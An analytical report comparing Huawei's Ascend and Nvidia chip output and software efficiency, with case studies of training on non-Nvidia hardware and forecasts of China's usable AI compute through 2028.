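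The 2028 forecast is sensitive to how much memory Nvidia gives its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, although early reports gave a terabyte and later ones as little as 192 gigabytes. More memory per chip would reduce Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte. According to Peddie, Huawei has also moved up the launch of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. The earlier launch could improve performance sooner, but it does not provide more memory.

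Huawei would remain well behind Nvidia even if China greatly expanded its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In an optimistic scenario for 2030, where Chinese wafer capacity for HBM reaches 18 times its level at the end of 2026, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million as early as 2028.

### Other estimates

Outsiders disagree about how many chips Huawei makes, even for past years. Estimates for 2025 ranged from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 for all of China to Patel and colleagues' 805,000 Ascends. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives two scenarios for 2026 in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Huawei makes one million chips in the median case and two million in the high case, which McGuire describes as very aggressive. In both cases, half are 910Cs and half are 950s.

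The table below converts these forecasts at the same rated speeds and compares them with Epoch AI's 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia.

| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei chips | H100-equivalents | Nvidia's output as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, domestic HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 | 100–120 |
| McGuire, median | 1 million | 630,000 | 36 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 26 |
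| McGuire, high | 2 million | 1.27 million | 18 |
| Patel and colleagues, no HBM limit | 5 million | 3.8 million | 6 |

McGuire, Patel and Patel's colleagues all argue for strict export controls, and a low estimate of Huawei's output especially helps McGuire's case. But the conclusion that Huawei is far behind Nvidia also holds at higher estimates. Huawei itself reportedly expects to ship 1.5 million chips, and even the five million it might make with unlimited memory would leave Nvidia six times ahead.

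### Both gaps on one scale

The hardware and software gaps multiply, so logarithms are a fair way to divide the total between them. If a country were behind by a factor of ten in hardware and a factor of ten in software, the combined gap would be a factor of 100, and each would account for half of it on a log scale.

**combined gap = hardware ratio × (Nvidia's MFU ÷ Ascend's MFU)**

**software's share = log(Nvidia's MFU ÷ Ascend's MFU) ÷ log(combined gap)**

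Suppose Ascend chips have an MFU of 30 per cent, the figure Huawei published for Pangu Ultra MoE, and Nvidia chips have 40 per cent. The software ratio of 1.33 then widens the hardware gap from 26-fold to about 35-fold, and software accounts for 8 per cent of the total gap on a log scale. If Ascend's MFU is instead the 11.67 per cent that *SLAI T-Rex* reports before software tuning, the gap grows to 90-fold and software's share to 27 per cent.

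The 40 per cent figure is an assumption, well above the 21 per cent that Reflection reported for its Beam model on Nvidia's GB300. The table therefore repeats the calculation with reported Nvidia values. It also includes the small MiniCPM5 model that the ForgeTrain researchers trained on both Ascend and H100 chips with standard software.

| Ascend MFU | Nvidia MFU | Software ratio | Combined gap | Software's share |
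|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (Pangu Ultra MoE, as published) | 40% (assumed) | 1.33 | 35 | 8% |
| 11.67% (T-Rex before tuning) | 40% (assumed) | 3.43 | 90 | 27% |
| 11.67% (T-Rex before tuning) | 21% (Beam) | 1.80 | 47 | 15% |
| 15% (Pangu Ultra MoE, usual counting rule) | 21% (Beam) | 1.40 | 37 | 9% |
| 18% (LongCat-2.0, estimated) | 21% (Beam) | 1.17 | 30 | 5% |
| 40.2% (MiniCPM5 1B) | 48.5% (MiniCPM5 1B) | 1.21 | 32 | 5% |

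The rows for Pangu under the usual rule and for LongCat are the most useful for large training runs, because they are based on the same method of counting operations as Beam's 21 per cent. The MiniCPM5 row is the closest match between models, but it comes from a tiny model on a few chips. The T-Rex rows are close to a worst case because they date from before tuning.

These ratios reflect more than software. Faster chips are harder to keep busy, so Beam's 21 per cent may not show all of Nvidia's software advantage. Tech Buzz China's higher estimate for training, that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends, implies an extra loss of 1.6 to 2 times for the Ascends. Some of that loss comes from the network, so software's share would be at most 13 to 18 per cent.

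For inference, memory bandwidth is often a better measure of hardware than peak throughput. By total bandwidth, the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate give Huawei the equivalent of about 1.15 million H100s, and Epoch's figures imply about 20 million for Nvidia, a hardware ratio of about 18. DeepSeek's production figures suggest that any loss from software is far smaller than that.

### How much better software could add

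Because MFU can't exceed 100 per cent, better software could make a chip at 30 per cent do at most 3.3 times as much work, and a chip at 18 per cent at most 5.6 times as much. The practical limits are lower, since even an H100 reaches only about three quarters of its rated speed on a single large matrix multiplication, and Huawei's best published MFU for a large training run is 52 per cent.

Even if all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 ran at 100 per cent while Nvidia's stayed at 40 per cent, Nvidia's would do more than ten times as much work. If Nvidia's ran at only 21 per cent, they would still do 5.5 times as much.

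The hardware ratio has no such ceiling and can keep growing as long as Nvidia's output grows faster than Huawei's. It is 26 with all of Huawei's memory sources and nearly 200 with domestic HBM alone. Unlimited HBM would raise Huawei's output from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 3.8 million, a 4.3-fold increase, whereas raising MFU from 30 to 40 per cent would increase usable compute by only a third.

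The 100 per cent limit applies to how efficiently a chip does the arithmetic, not to how much arithmetic a model needs. Better algorithms, such as sparse attention, are often called software too, and they can keep reducing the arithmetic needed per answer. But an algorithm that does this on Ascend chips usually does it on Nvidia chips as well, so it makes Chinese models cheaper to run without doing much to close the gap.

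### Stocks, imports and rented chips

Annual production is a poor measure of how many chips a country already has. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Together with Epoch AI's figure for 2026, that comes to roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents over three years. A similar sum for Nvidia, based on McGuire's production figures for 2024 and 2025, gives about 34 million. Using these totals lowers the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's only from 26 to 21, because both companies' recent output is so much larger than their earlier output.

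China's Nvidia chips make a bigger difference, but they are hard to count. Blablová and Rahman estimate that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024, and that smugglers brought in tens of thousands of more powerful ones. Many of the legal chips were H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with export rules. An H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's rated speed, so even a million would count as fewer than 170,000 H100s. Comparing them by speed undervalues H20s for inference, because they have more memory than H100s. Nvidia's chief executive said its share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 90 per cent to 50 per cent by May 2025. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes a further retreat, but the chips Nvidia sold earlier are still useful.

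Larger imports would quickly reduce the shortage. McGuire considers a scenario in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so these chips would count as three million H100 equivalents, more than three times Huawei's total output that year.

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad. According to Patel and colleagues, ByteDance trained its Seed models on an American cloud and could use the newest Blackwell chips through Oracle and Google. If Chinese companies rented 200,000 Blackwells, each rated at about 2.3 H100s, they would gain 460,000 H100-equivalents, equal to half of Huawei's annual output. Imported and rented Nvidia chips reduce both the chip shortage and the software gap, because they come with CUDA.

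Nvidia's output is also an imperfect measure of American computing power, because Nvidia sells all over the world and the United States has other large chip designers. Patel and colleagues put the American share of the world's deployed computing power at more than 70 per cent. McGuire estimates that Google's chips added 34 per cent to Nvidia's total in 2025, while Cambricon's might add 12 per cent to Huawei's. Including Google and Cambricon raises the ratio from 26 to 31, and assigning 70 per cent of the American chips to the United States lowers it to about 22.

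With a software ratio of 1.4, software would account for more than half of the combined gap only if China had more than 70 per cent of America's nominal computing power. Imports and rented chips narrow the hardware gap, but nothing in these estimates suggests that China is that close.

### Runs that never finish

Comparing MFU can hide a more serious software problem, which is that bad software can stop a training run from finishing. Better software can increase the output of a set of chips only up to a limit, but a run that never finishes produces no model however many chips it uses. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train R2 on Ascend chips and couldn't complete the run. More chips of the same kind wouldn't have helped, and could have made the run less stable. If software caused the failure, the strong claim that software limits a country more than chip supply does was true of that job.

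Extending this to the whole country is much harder. Chips that can't complete a large training run can still serve models, so their usable compute doesn't fall to zero. Since DeepSeek's attempt, Meituan and China Telecom have reported completing large training runs on domestic hardware, so an unfinished run is now a risk rather than the normal result. The risk is probably still serious for a lab that wants to train a new architecture on tens of thousands of Ascends, and software could limit such a lab more than chip supply does for months.

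DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 paper that McGuire cites. This is ambiguous evidence of a chip shortage, because a lab that had Ascends but couldn't use them would also lack computing power. DeepSeek's reported order for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs is clearer evidence, since that is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

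## Comparison with other countries and companies

Google has trained AI models on its own chips, without CUDA, since 2017, helped by having the chip designers, compiler writers and model developers on its own staff. National programmes on unusual hardware have also produced working models, though much smaller ones, and usually with help from the chipmaker or the computer's operator. In India and South Korea, by contrast, researchers and start-ups have access to thousands of Nvidia chips, with the best software available, but many of those chips are idle.

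### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Google began using its first training chip, the TPU v2, a year after it announced an earlier TPU that could only run models that were already trained. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reviews the five generations of training chips up to 2025. Peak 16-bit throughput per chip rose fifty-fold, from 46 trillion operations per second to 2,307 trillion, but the basic design hardly changed. Each chip has two large cores built around units that multiply matrices.

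This stability saved Google a lot of software work. Every TPU generation has used the same compiler, XLA, so when a new TPU has larger matrix units, Google's engineers can reuse most of their earlier optimizations. The layers above the compiler changed more. Developers first wrote TPU programs in TensorFlow, an older Google framework, and now mostly use JAX. Google has also added Pallas, a language for writing kernels by hand, so specialists can evidently still make some programs faster than even a mature compiler can.

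Google's model developers can start tuning for a new TPU before its release, which outside developers usually can't. Google's own work is also fairly uniform. Transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, made up 74 per cent of its TPU training in 2026, so one faster attention kernel helps most of the fleet.

Google reports a productive time of 93 per cent for Gemini 2.5, which it trained on several clusters of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre. Reflection's figure for Beam was 77 per cent, or about 84 per cent excluding the time it used the cluster for something else. Part of Google's advantage comes from its hardware. Since the TPU v4, optical switches have let its software replace a broken block of 64 chips with a working one from elsewhere in the cluster. Without them, a job on 2,048 chips would depend on 512 particular host computers. If each host were available 99.9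 per cent of the time, all 512 would be available at once only 60 per cent of the time.

Jouppi and colleagues, who all work at Google, do not say how many engineers were involved. Google had a usable training platform by 2017 and has been improving it since.

Anthropic is a better test of whether an outside lab can do without CUDA, because it trains its Claude models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as on Nvidia's. When Anthropic expanded its partnership with Amazon in November 2024, it announced that its engineers were writing low-level kernels for Trainium and contributing to Neuron, Amazon's software for the chip. Anthropic, the main user of Trainium, thus shared the software work with Amazon, much as DeepSeek does with Huawei. Most customers can't do this, and Bruegel writes that Amazon, Google and Meta still rely largely on PyTorch and CUDA for broad adoption, because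 few companies will rewrite their code and give up well-tuned libraries for uncertain performance.

### AMD chips on Finland's LUMI

LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, has 11,912 AMD MI250X GPUs. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) gives its peak 16-bit throughput as 4,562 petaflops, slightly more than the 4,313 of Leonardo, an Italian machine with Nvidia A100s. However, LUMI's first users had to adapt software written mainly for Nvidia chips.

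Very few people did the early work of adapting training software to AMD chips. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes an AMD version of Megatron-DeepSpeed, a popular training framework. The paper's list of contributions credits two people with enabling high-performance training. The researchers then trained many models side by side on as many as 8,800 GPUs. According to *FinGPT* (2023), the adaptation included the framework's CUDA kernels. The team could convert these kernels because AMD's platform imitates CUDA. Converting them is much easier than writing new ones for Ascend.

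Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues (2024) reused the code to train a model with 34 billion weights on 512 GPUs. Their paper, *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, reports 49,618 trillion operations per second, or 25 per cent of peak. But that figure appears to include repeated work, because the run saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. At 174,378 tokens per second and six operations per weight per token, the MFU was 18 per cent.

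Each GPU therefore did about 69 trillion useful operations per second, almost the same as the 67 trillion estimated for each of LongCat-2.0's accelerators. The rated speeds are also close, at 383 trillion for the MI250X and an assumed 376 trillion for LongCat's chips. Meituan's job was harder because it trained a mixture-of-experts model on about a hundred times as many chips. By 2026, the software for Chinese chips was apparently at least as good for large-scale training as the software this European team had for AMD's chips about two years earlier.

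Poro averaged 66 on a set of Finnish tests, compared with 53 for Meta's Llama 33B, but scored about nine points lower than Llama in English. The port itself probably did little harm to model quality. *OLMo* (2024) reports training the same model on LUMI and on Nvidia A100s with one codebase, and the two versions had nearly identical test results after two trillion tokens.

Within about two years, many later users could take for granted a port that had been part of a research project. *MiniLingua* (2025) acknowledges Luukkonen for sharing an AMD version of another framework. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) lists numbered releases of PyTorch and other common packages, combined with the team's own training code.

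LUMI's efficiency does not seem to have improved as clearly. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-weight model, described in *TildeOpen LLM*, on two trillion tokens in about 1.5 million GPU-hours. That is 17 per cent of peak, including any stoppages in those hours. But each MI250X contains two processors, and *Register Always Matters* (2025) counts them as two GPUs. If Bergmanis and colleagues did the same, their figure would be 35 per cent. The model did well in smaller European languages, and in some of them it made less than a tenth as many errors as Google's Gemma 2.

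Software can need porting to systems with Nvidia chips too. *RedPajama* (2024) used Summit, an American supercomputer that combined Nvidia V100s with IBM processors, and had to rebuild PyTorch from source code. The V100 also lacks bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format for stable training, so *RedPajama* used another format and a lower learning rate.

### Japan's Fugaku

Japan's Fugaku, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2020 and early 2021, has no accelerators. It runs on CPUs that Fujitsu designed for scientific computing. Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) describes how seven organizations used it to train a language model with 13 billion weights on 380 billion tokens.

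Four of the seven organizations worked on the software, including Fujitsu and RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku. They ported Megatron-DeepSpeed to Fugaku, made matrix multiplication six times as fast and tripled the speed of communication. These large gains suggest that the existing libraries were poorly suited to language models. The team did not publish its model FLOPs utilization (MFU). The model scored 5.5 on a Japanese conversation test, the best result among open models trained from scratch on Japanese developers' own data.

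Software could not have made Fugaku competitive with a large GPU cluster. *Digital transformation of droplet/aerosol infection risk assessment realized on "Fugaku"* (2021), a study of how COVID-19 spreads, puts each node's peak at 12.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The 13,824 nodes in the training run therefore had the same theoretical peak as about 170 H100s, and the whole machine had that of about 2,000. The full run needed roughly 3 × 10²² operations, which LongCat's cluster could have done in two and a half hours.

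### The Jais models on Cerebras systems

Cerebras, an American company, makes each of its processors from almost an entire silicon wafer. Cerebras and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, built two clusters of 64 machines each. *Jais 2* (2026) describes training Arabic models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights on these clusters.

Cerebras stores all the weights in a separate memory system and sends them to every machine one layer at a time. Each machine processes different text. The network adds up the results and returns them to the memory system, which updates the weights. Developers can therefore use more machines without working out a new way to divide the model, which they often have to do on GPUs.

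Sixty-four machines ran nearly 64 times as fast as one. This shows that they lost little time to communication, but not how efficiently each machine ran, because machines running at 10 per cent of peak could scale just as well. Cerebras was a partner in developing the models, so the team had direct access to people who knew the hardware. The team could spend much of its effort on the training data and ran 56 experiments on the data mixture alone.

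The team ran the last stage of training, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, on Nvidia A100s and H100s instead of the platform. It does not give a reason, but switching between generating answers and updating weights may have been awkward on a system designed for ordinary training. Jais 2 led the open models on two Arabic benchmarks in the team's comparison.

The national models all required far less arithmetic than LongCat-2.0. The table counts operations by the usual rule.

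| Model | Hardware | Total operations | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM | 13,824 CPU nodes | 0.3 × 10²³ | not published |
| Poro 34B | 512 AMD GPUs | 2 × 10²³ | 18% |
| TildeOpen | 768 AMD GPUs | 3.6 × 10²³ | 17%, or 35% if hours are per processor |
| Jais 2 70B | up to 64 Cerebras systems | about 9 × 10²³ | not published |
| LongCat-2.0 | reportedly 50,000 Chinese chips | 100 × 10²³ | about 18% |

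These projects are good evidence that a small team can port a standard model to unusual hardware, but much weaker evidence about training a leading model, since the largest of them needed less than a tenth of LongCat's computation.

### Idle Nvidia chips in India and South Korea

A country with Nvidia chips already has a mature software platform, so if its chips sit idle, the cause must be something else, such as too few engineers, too few customers or slow administration.

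India's government offers start-ups and researchers subsidized GPUs through the IndiaAI Mission. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* puts the total at more than 38,000. The government approves private cloud companies to supply the GPUs and pays part of the bill, but it does not own most of them. The companies' price list includes Nvidia's B200, Intel's Gaudi 2 and much smaller chips, so the total combines very unequal hardware.

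The website veda.ng gives figures that The Economic Times took from an IndiaAI letter to the cloud companies:

| Stage | GPUs | Share of committed GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by cloud companies | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| Actually used | 7,418 | 22% |

Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reports a higher figure, with 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs in use. That is also 38 per cent, so the figure may refer to assigned chips.

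Most of the loss came before users' engineers had access to the chips. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes it to slow deployment, slow allocation and the finances of the companies that would use the chips. Even with the subsidy, users reportedly pay about 60 per cent of the price, or around 3.8 million rupees a month for 64 H100s on a monthly contract.

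A shortage of talent may still play a part. The portal had only about 300 users, and start-ups must show some experience in AI to qualify, so a lack of experienced people could appear in the figures as a lack of eligible applicants. Some of the 5,220 assigned but unused GPUs may also have been idle because no one was available who could set up the work. But these figures don't show that a shortage of engineers was the main limit.

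South Korea's government bought newer chips but still had trouble keeping them in use. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reports that 51.8 per cent of 10,104 Nvidia B200s and H200s were in use in September 2026. 남 and 한 (2026) found in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* that 70 per cent of the GPUs in a state support programme ran less than half the time, and wrote that the causes still needed examination.

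South Korea's planned total is even less useful as a measure of current capability. About 81 per cent of the 260,000 GPUs the government has announced are companies' own purchase plans, according to 한 (2026), *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"*. The government also counts chips as secured once it has signed a contract or placed an order, before they arrive.

India's 22 per cent is within the 20 to 30 per cent that Reuters' sources gave for China's local computing centres, though the definitions may differ. India's users had CUDA, so low use in a public programme is poor evidence that a country's chips have bad software.

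### One large user and a country of small ones

The teams that succeeded on unusual hardware ran Transformers, which mostly consist of the same few operations, and worked with people who had built or operated the machine. Google could repeat this success because it kept the same engineers and code from one chip to the next. LUMI's users did so by passing code from one project to another.

A large user also gains far more from each improvement. Suppose a team spends $1 million on engineers and makes its model run 10 per cent faster on chips that cost $16,000 each, the approximate price of an Ascend 950DT in DeepSeek's reported order. The gain is worth another 1,000 chips, or $16 million, to a team with 10,000 chips, but only about $75,000 to one with 47, the average for a project in South Korea's programme. The team recovers its $1 million only if the model runs on at least 625 chips.

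Small users also need a wider range of software. If a platform supports 99 per cent of the operations people want, a program that uses 50 of them at random has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of running without a missing operation. A company with one main program can write the missing operations once, but a country with thousands of different programs would have to help about 40 per cent of their owners, many of whom have no kernel engineer. This is a good reason for a public computing centre to pay more for Nvidia chips. *Europe deploys a record 35 new Nvidia AI supercomputers* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the new machines will serve more than three million researchers, a promotional figure but a fair indication of how varied the work could be.

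China's position is easier than one would expect from its number of potential users, because a few large companies, such as ByteDance, hold much of its computing power. If most Chinese businesses send requests to models that ByteDance, Alibaba or DeepSeek runs, only those companies have to make their software work on domestic chips. University groups, small labs and start-ups that want to train something new are the most exposed to weak software. They may own few of the country's chips, so their difficulties would hardly affect an estimate of its total usable compute, but they could still slow research into new kinds of model.

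## What the evidence means for capability forecasts

To forecast a country's AI capability from its chips, an analyst estimates how many chips it has, how much computing power they provide, and what models that computing power will produce. Chip software mainly affects the second step, and closing China's entire software gap with Nvidia would raise its total computing power by about a quarter. Uncertainty about chip supply changes that total far more. The third step is the weakest, because the best Chinese model is only about three months behind the American ones on a recent measure, despite a much larger gap in computing power.

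### How existing forecasts treat software

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It gives China about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. It mentions that China's older technology is harder to work with, but does not quantify the difficulty.

Correcting for weaker software would change China's 12 per cent share very little. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so China's share would be 2.4 million. If half of those were Ascends, and weaker software cut their output by a fifth relative to Nvidia's chips, China's share would fall to about 11 per cent.

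In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power and China had 15 per cent. The survey added up the chips' rated speeds, which amounts to assuming that everyone's software is equally good. Epoch AI's later comparison of Huawei and Nvidia does the same.

In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman calculated that the Ascends Huawei hoped to make that year could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations annually. They thought this was probably still too little for a leading model, because dozens of developers shared the chips, much of the time went to inference, and large Ascend clusters had a poor MFU. They gave no figures for these losses. LongCat-2.0 ran at an estimated 16 per cent of peak, including stoppages. At that rate, the chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations a year, enough for about 160 runs of LongCat's size. The sharing of chips among dozens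 of developers was therefore a much better reason for doubt than the low MFU.

The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts hardly depend on national chip totals. They use effective compute, which can be written as:

**effective compute = training operations × algorithmic efficiency**

A lab that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can train an equally capable model with half the operations. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate how much effective compute it would take to build an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. Their preferred method extrapolates from how much AI already speeds up programmers.

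In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Outsiders can do little to check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

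These forecasts concern the leading company, which already has good software for its chips. Anyone applying them to a Chinese lab would have to lower them to account for weaker software. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps its weights. A country with stolen weights only needs to run the model, so its inference software would matter more than its training software.

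Forecasters can also assume parity between chip platforms without saying so. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* estimates the compute behind Anthropic's Mythos model by assuming either 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, running for three months at 40 per cent utilisation. Both versions come to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, but they match only because the comment assumes the same utilisation for Amazon's younger platform as for Nvidia's.

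### A corrected forecast for China

A forecast for China needs separate software factors for training and inference. Each factor is the share of rated speed that Ascend chips achieve, divided by the share Nvidia chips achieve on similar work, so a factor of 1 means the two shares are equal.

**usable compute = H100-equivalents × (training share × training factor + inference share × inference factor)**

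This measure expresses usable compute as the number of H100s running Nvidia's software that would do the same work. It does not account for idle chips, which need a separate correction.

For training, 0.7 is a reasonable starting factor. Excluding stoppages, Pangu Ultra MoE reached 15 per cent of peak, LongCat about 18 and Reflection's Beam 21. Dividing the two Chinese figures by Beam's gives 0.71 and 0.86, while Tech Buzz China's estimates imply 0.5 to 0.6. For inference, differences in memory and rated speed explain most of the reported gap, so a factor of 0.85 allows for a modest software loss. The 0.85 figure is a judgement, because nobody has published a clean comparison.

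This forecast assumes that 30 per cent of China's Ascends do training and the rest do inference. It starts with an estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents that Huawei made from 2024 to 2026, and adds a million in 2027 and another million in 2028. A million a year is slightly more than Epoch AI expects for 2026 and about what it expects Huawei to make from Chinese HBM in 2028. On paper, the total would be 2.6 million at the end of 2027 and 3.6 million a year later.

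On the first path, both factors stay at their current values. On the second, they rise steadily to 1 at the end of 2028. On the third, AI-written code brings them to 1 by the end of 2027. The table gives usable compute in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Path | Training, end of 2027 | Total, end of 2027 | Training, end of 2028 | Total, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant discount | 0.55 | 2.1 | 0.76 | 2.9 |
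| Closed within two years | 0.66 | 2.3 | 1.08 | 3.6 |
| Closed quickly by AI-written code | 0.78 | 2.6 | 1.08 | 3.6 |

Closing the gap adds 43 per cent to training compute but only 24 per cent to the total. AI-written code gives China 11 per cent more at the end of 2027 than the two-year path does, but no lasting advantage after that. With a training factor of 0.5, the constant path would still reach 2.7 million in 2028, instead of 2.9 million.

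The third path is optimistic. In ForgeTrain's longer training runs on Ascend, the AI-written software gained 8 to 10 per cent, which would raise a factor of 0.7 only to about 0.77 even if Nvidia's software did not improve. New software written mainly for the 950 may also not help many of the older Ascend 910s. However, the factor could exceed 1, because a slower chip is easier to keep busy.

Changing the assumptions about supply has a much larger effect. The next table gives totals for the end of 2028, again in millions.

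| Supply | Constant discount | Discount closed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the expected production in 2027 and 2028 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Expected production | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Expected production plus three million imported Nvidia H200s | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Expected production plus smuggled HBM equal to ten times China's 2028 output | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The imported H200s are not discounted, because they run CUDA. Epoch AI considers the smuggling case implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion. Even excluding that case, supply changes the constant-discount total by a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.24 for software. Forecasters should therefore spend most of their research time on import licences and memory production.

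### Why a 2025 discount is out of date

An analyst who still used the discount from 2025 evidence would now underrate China. With Huawei's earlier software, Pangu Ultra MoE reached about 9.5 per cent of peak under the usual counting rule, which is 0.45 times Beam's 21 per cent. Applying that factor to the 2028 forecast would give China 0.49 million usable H100-equivalents for training. The factor of 0.7 gives 0.76 million, and the 0.86 from LongCat's steady running gives 0.93 million, so the old discount would understate training capability by a third to a half.

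The comparison is loose because the models and clusters differed. But Ascends were training large models within about a year of DeepSeek's failed R2 run, so it would have been wrong to infer from that failure that they could not, and to use a factor of zero for their training capacity.

Forecasters can also overcorrect, since a lab with an unusual model may still face something close to the 2025 discount. It is better to state which date, chip and type of model each factor applies to, and to revise the factor whenever a lab publishes its tokens per second and number of chips.

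### Algorithms against compute

Anthropic has cast doubt on inferring capability from compute. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent capability growth. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many took far fewer and that people tend to overestimate the company's training compute.

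backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit of 10²⁶ includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement covers "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The earlier estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Mythos could therefore still be right. Nesov also guesses that algorithms found in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given model to about a third.

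Judged by chip totals alone, China could easily carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations. At 16 per cent of peak, again with stoppages included, the run would take about 81,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or 9 per cent of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. LongCat's reported cluster of 50,000 chips would need about 400 days, which is too slow to be useful, but a cluster four times as large could finish in a little over three months if it ran as efficiently. National chip totals are therefore no reason to rule out a Chinese model of this size, and it matters more whether a lab can get that many chips working in one cluster.

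A compute gap can also be expressed as the time algorithmic progress would take to offset it. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a lab with a software factor of 0.7 could make up the loss in about four months. Offsetting the 26-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's production would take three years. If efficiency rose tenfold a year instead, the same gaps would take two months and 17 months to offset.

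The assumed rate of progress is a larger source of error than the chip software. Over two years, threefold annual progress multiplies effective compute by 9, and sixfold progress multiplies it by 36. Choosing the wrong rate would put a forecast off by a factor of four, while the difference between a training factor of 0.7 and parity is only a factor of 1.43.

None of this makes compute unimportant, because labs need chips to find better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the two inputs combine like this:

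**rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

In this model, a lab with equal staff and a twenty-sixth of the compute would progress 4.3 times more slowly. A software factor of 0.7 would slow it by only 15 per cent. Tadepalli argues that extra research compute explains much of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI.

A lab short of chips can copy better algorithms from others, but it may benefit less from them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithms help more in larger training runs. In Davidson's invented example, switching to a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A forecast that multiplies a small country's compute by a leading American lab's efficiency gains would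 then be too high.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag proprietary models by about three months on the latest measurement. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the lag from the day a public proprietary model first matched the open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it still led the open-weight models, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so it depends a good deal on the date of measurement.

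The size of the gap also depends on the test. Raschka uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, on which Kimi scored 337, 8 per cent behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, at 368. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁瑞峰, 2026) reports a gap of 28 per cent on the same company's main index, where Kimi scored 47 and Fable 65. Artificial Analysis had added harder reasoning, real software engineering and more private test questions to the main index in late October. A Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world on the old version did much worse on the new one, where K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, is twelfth.

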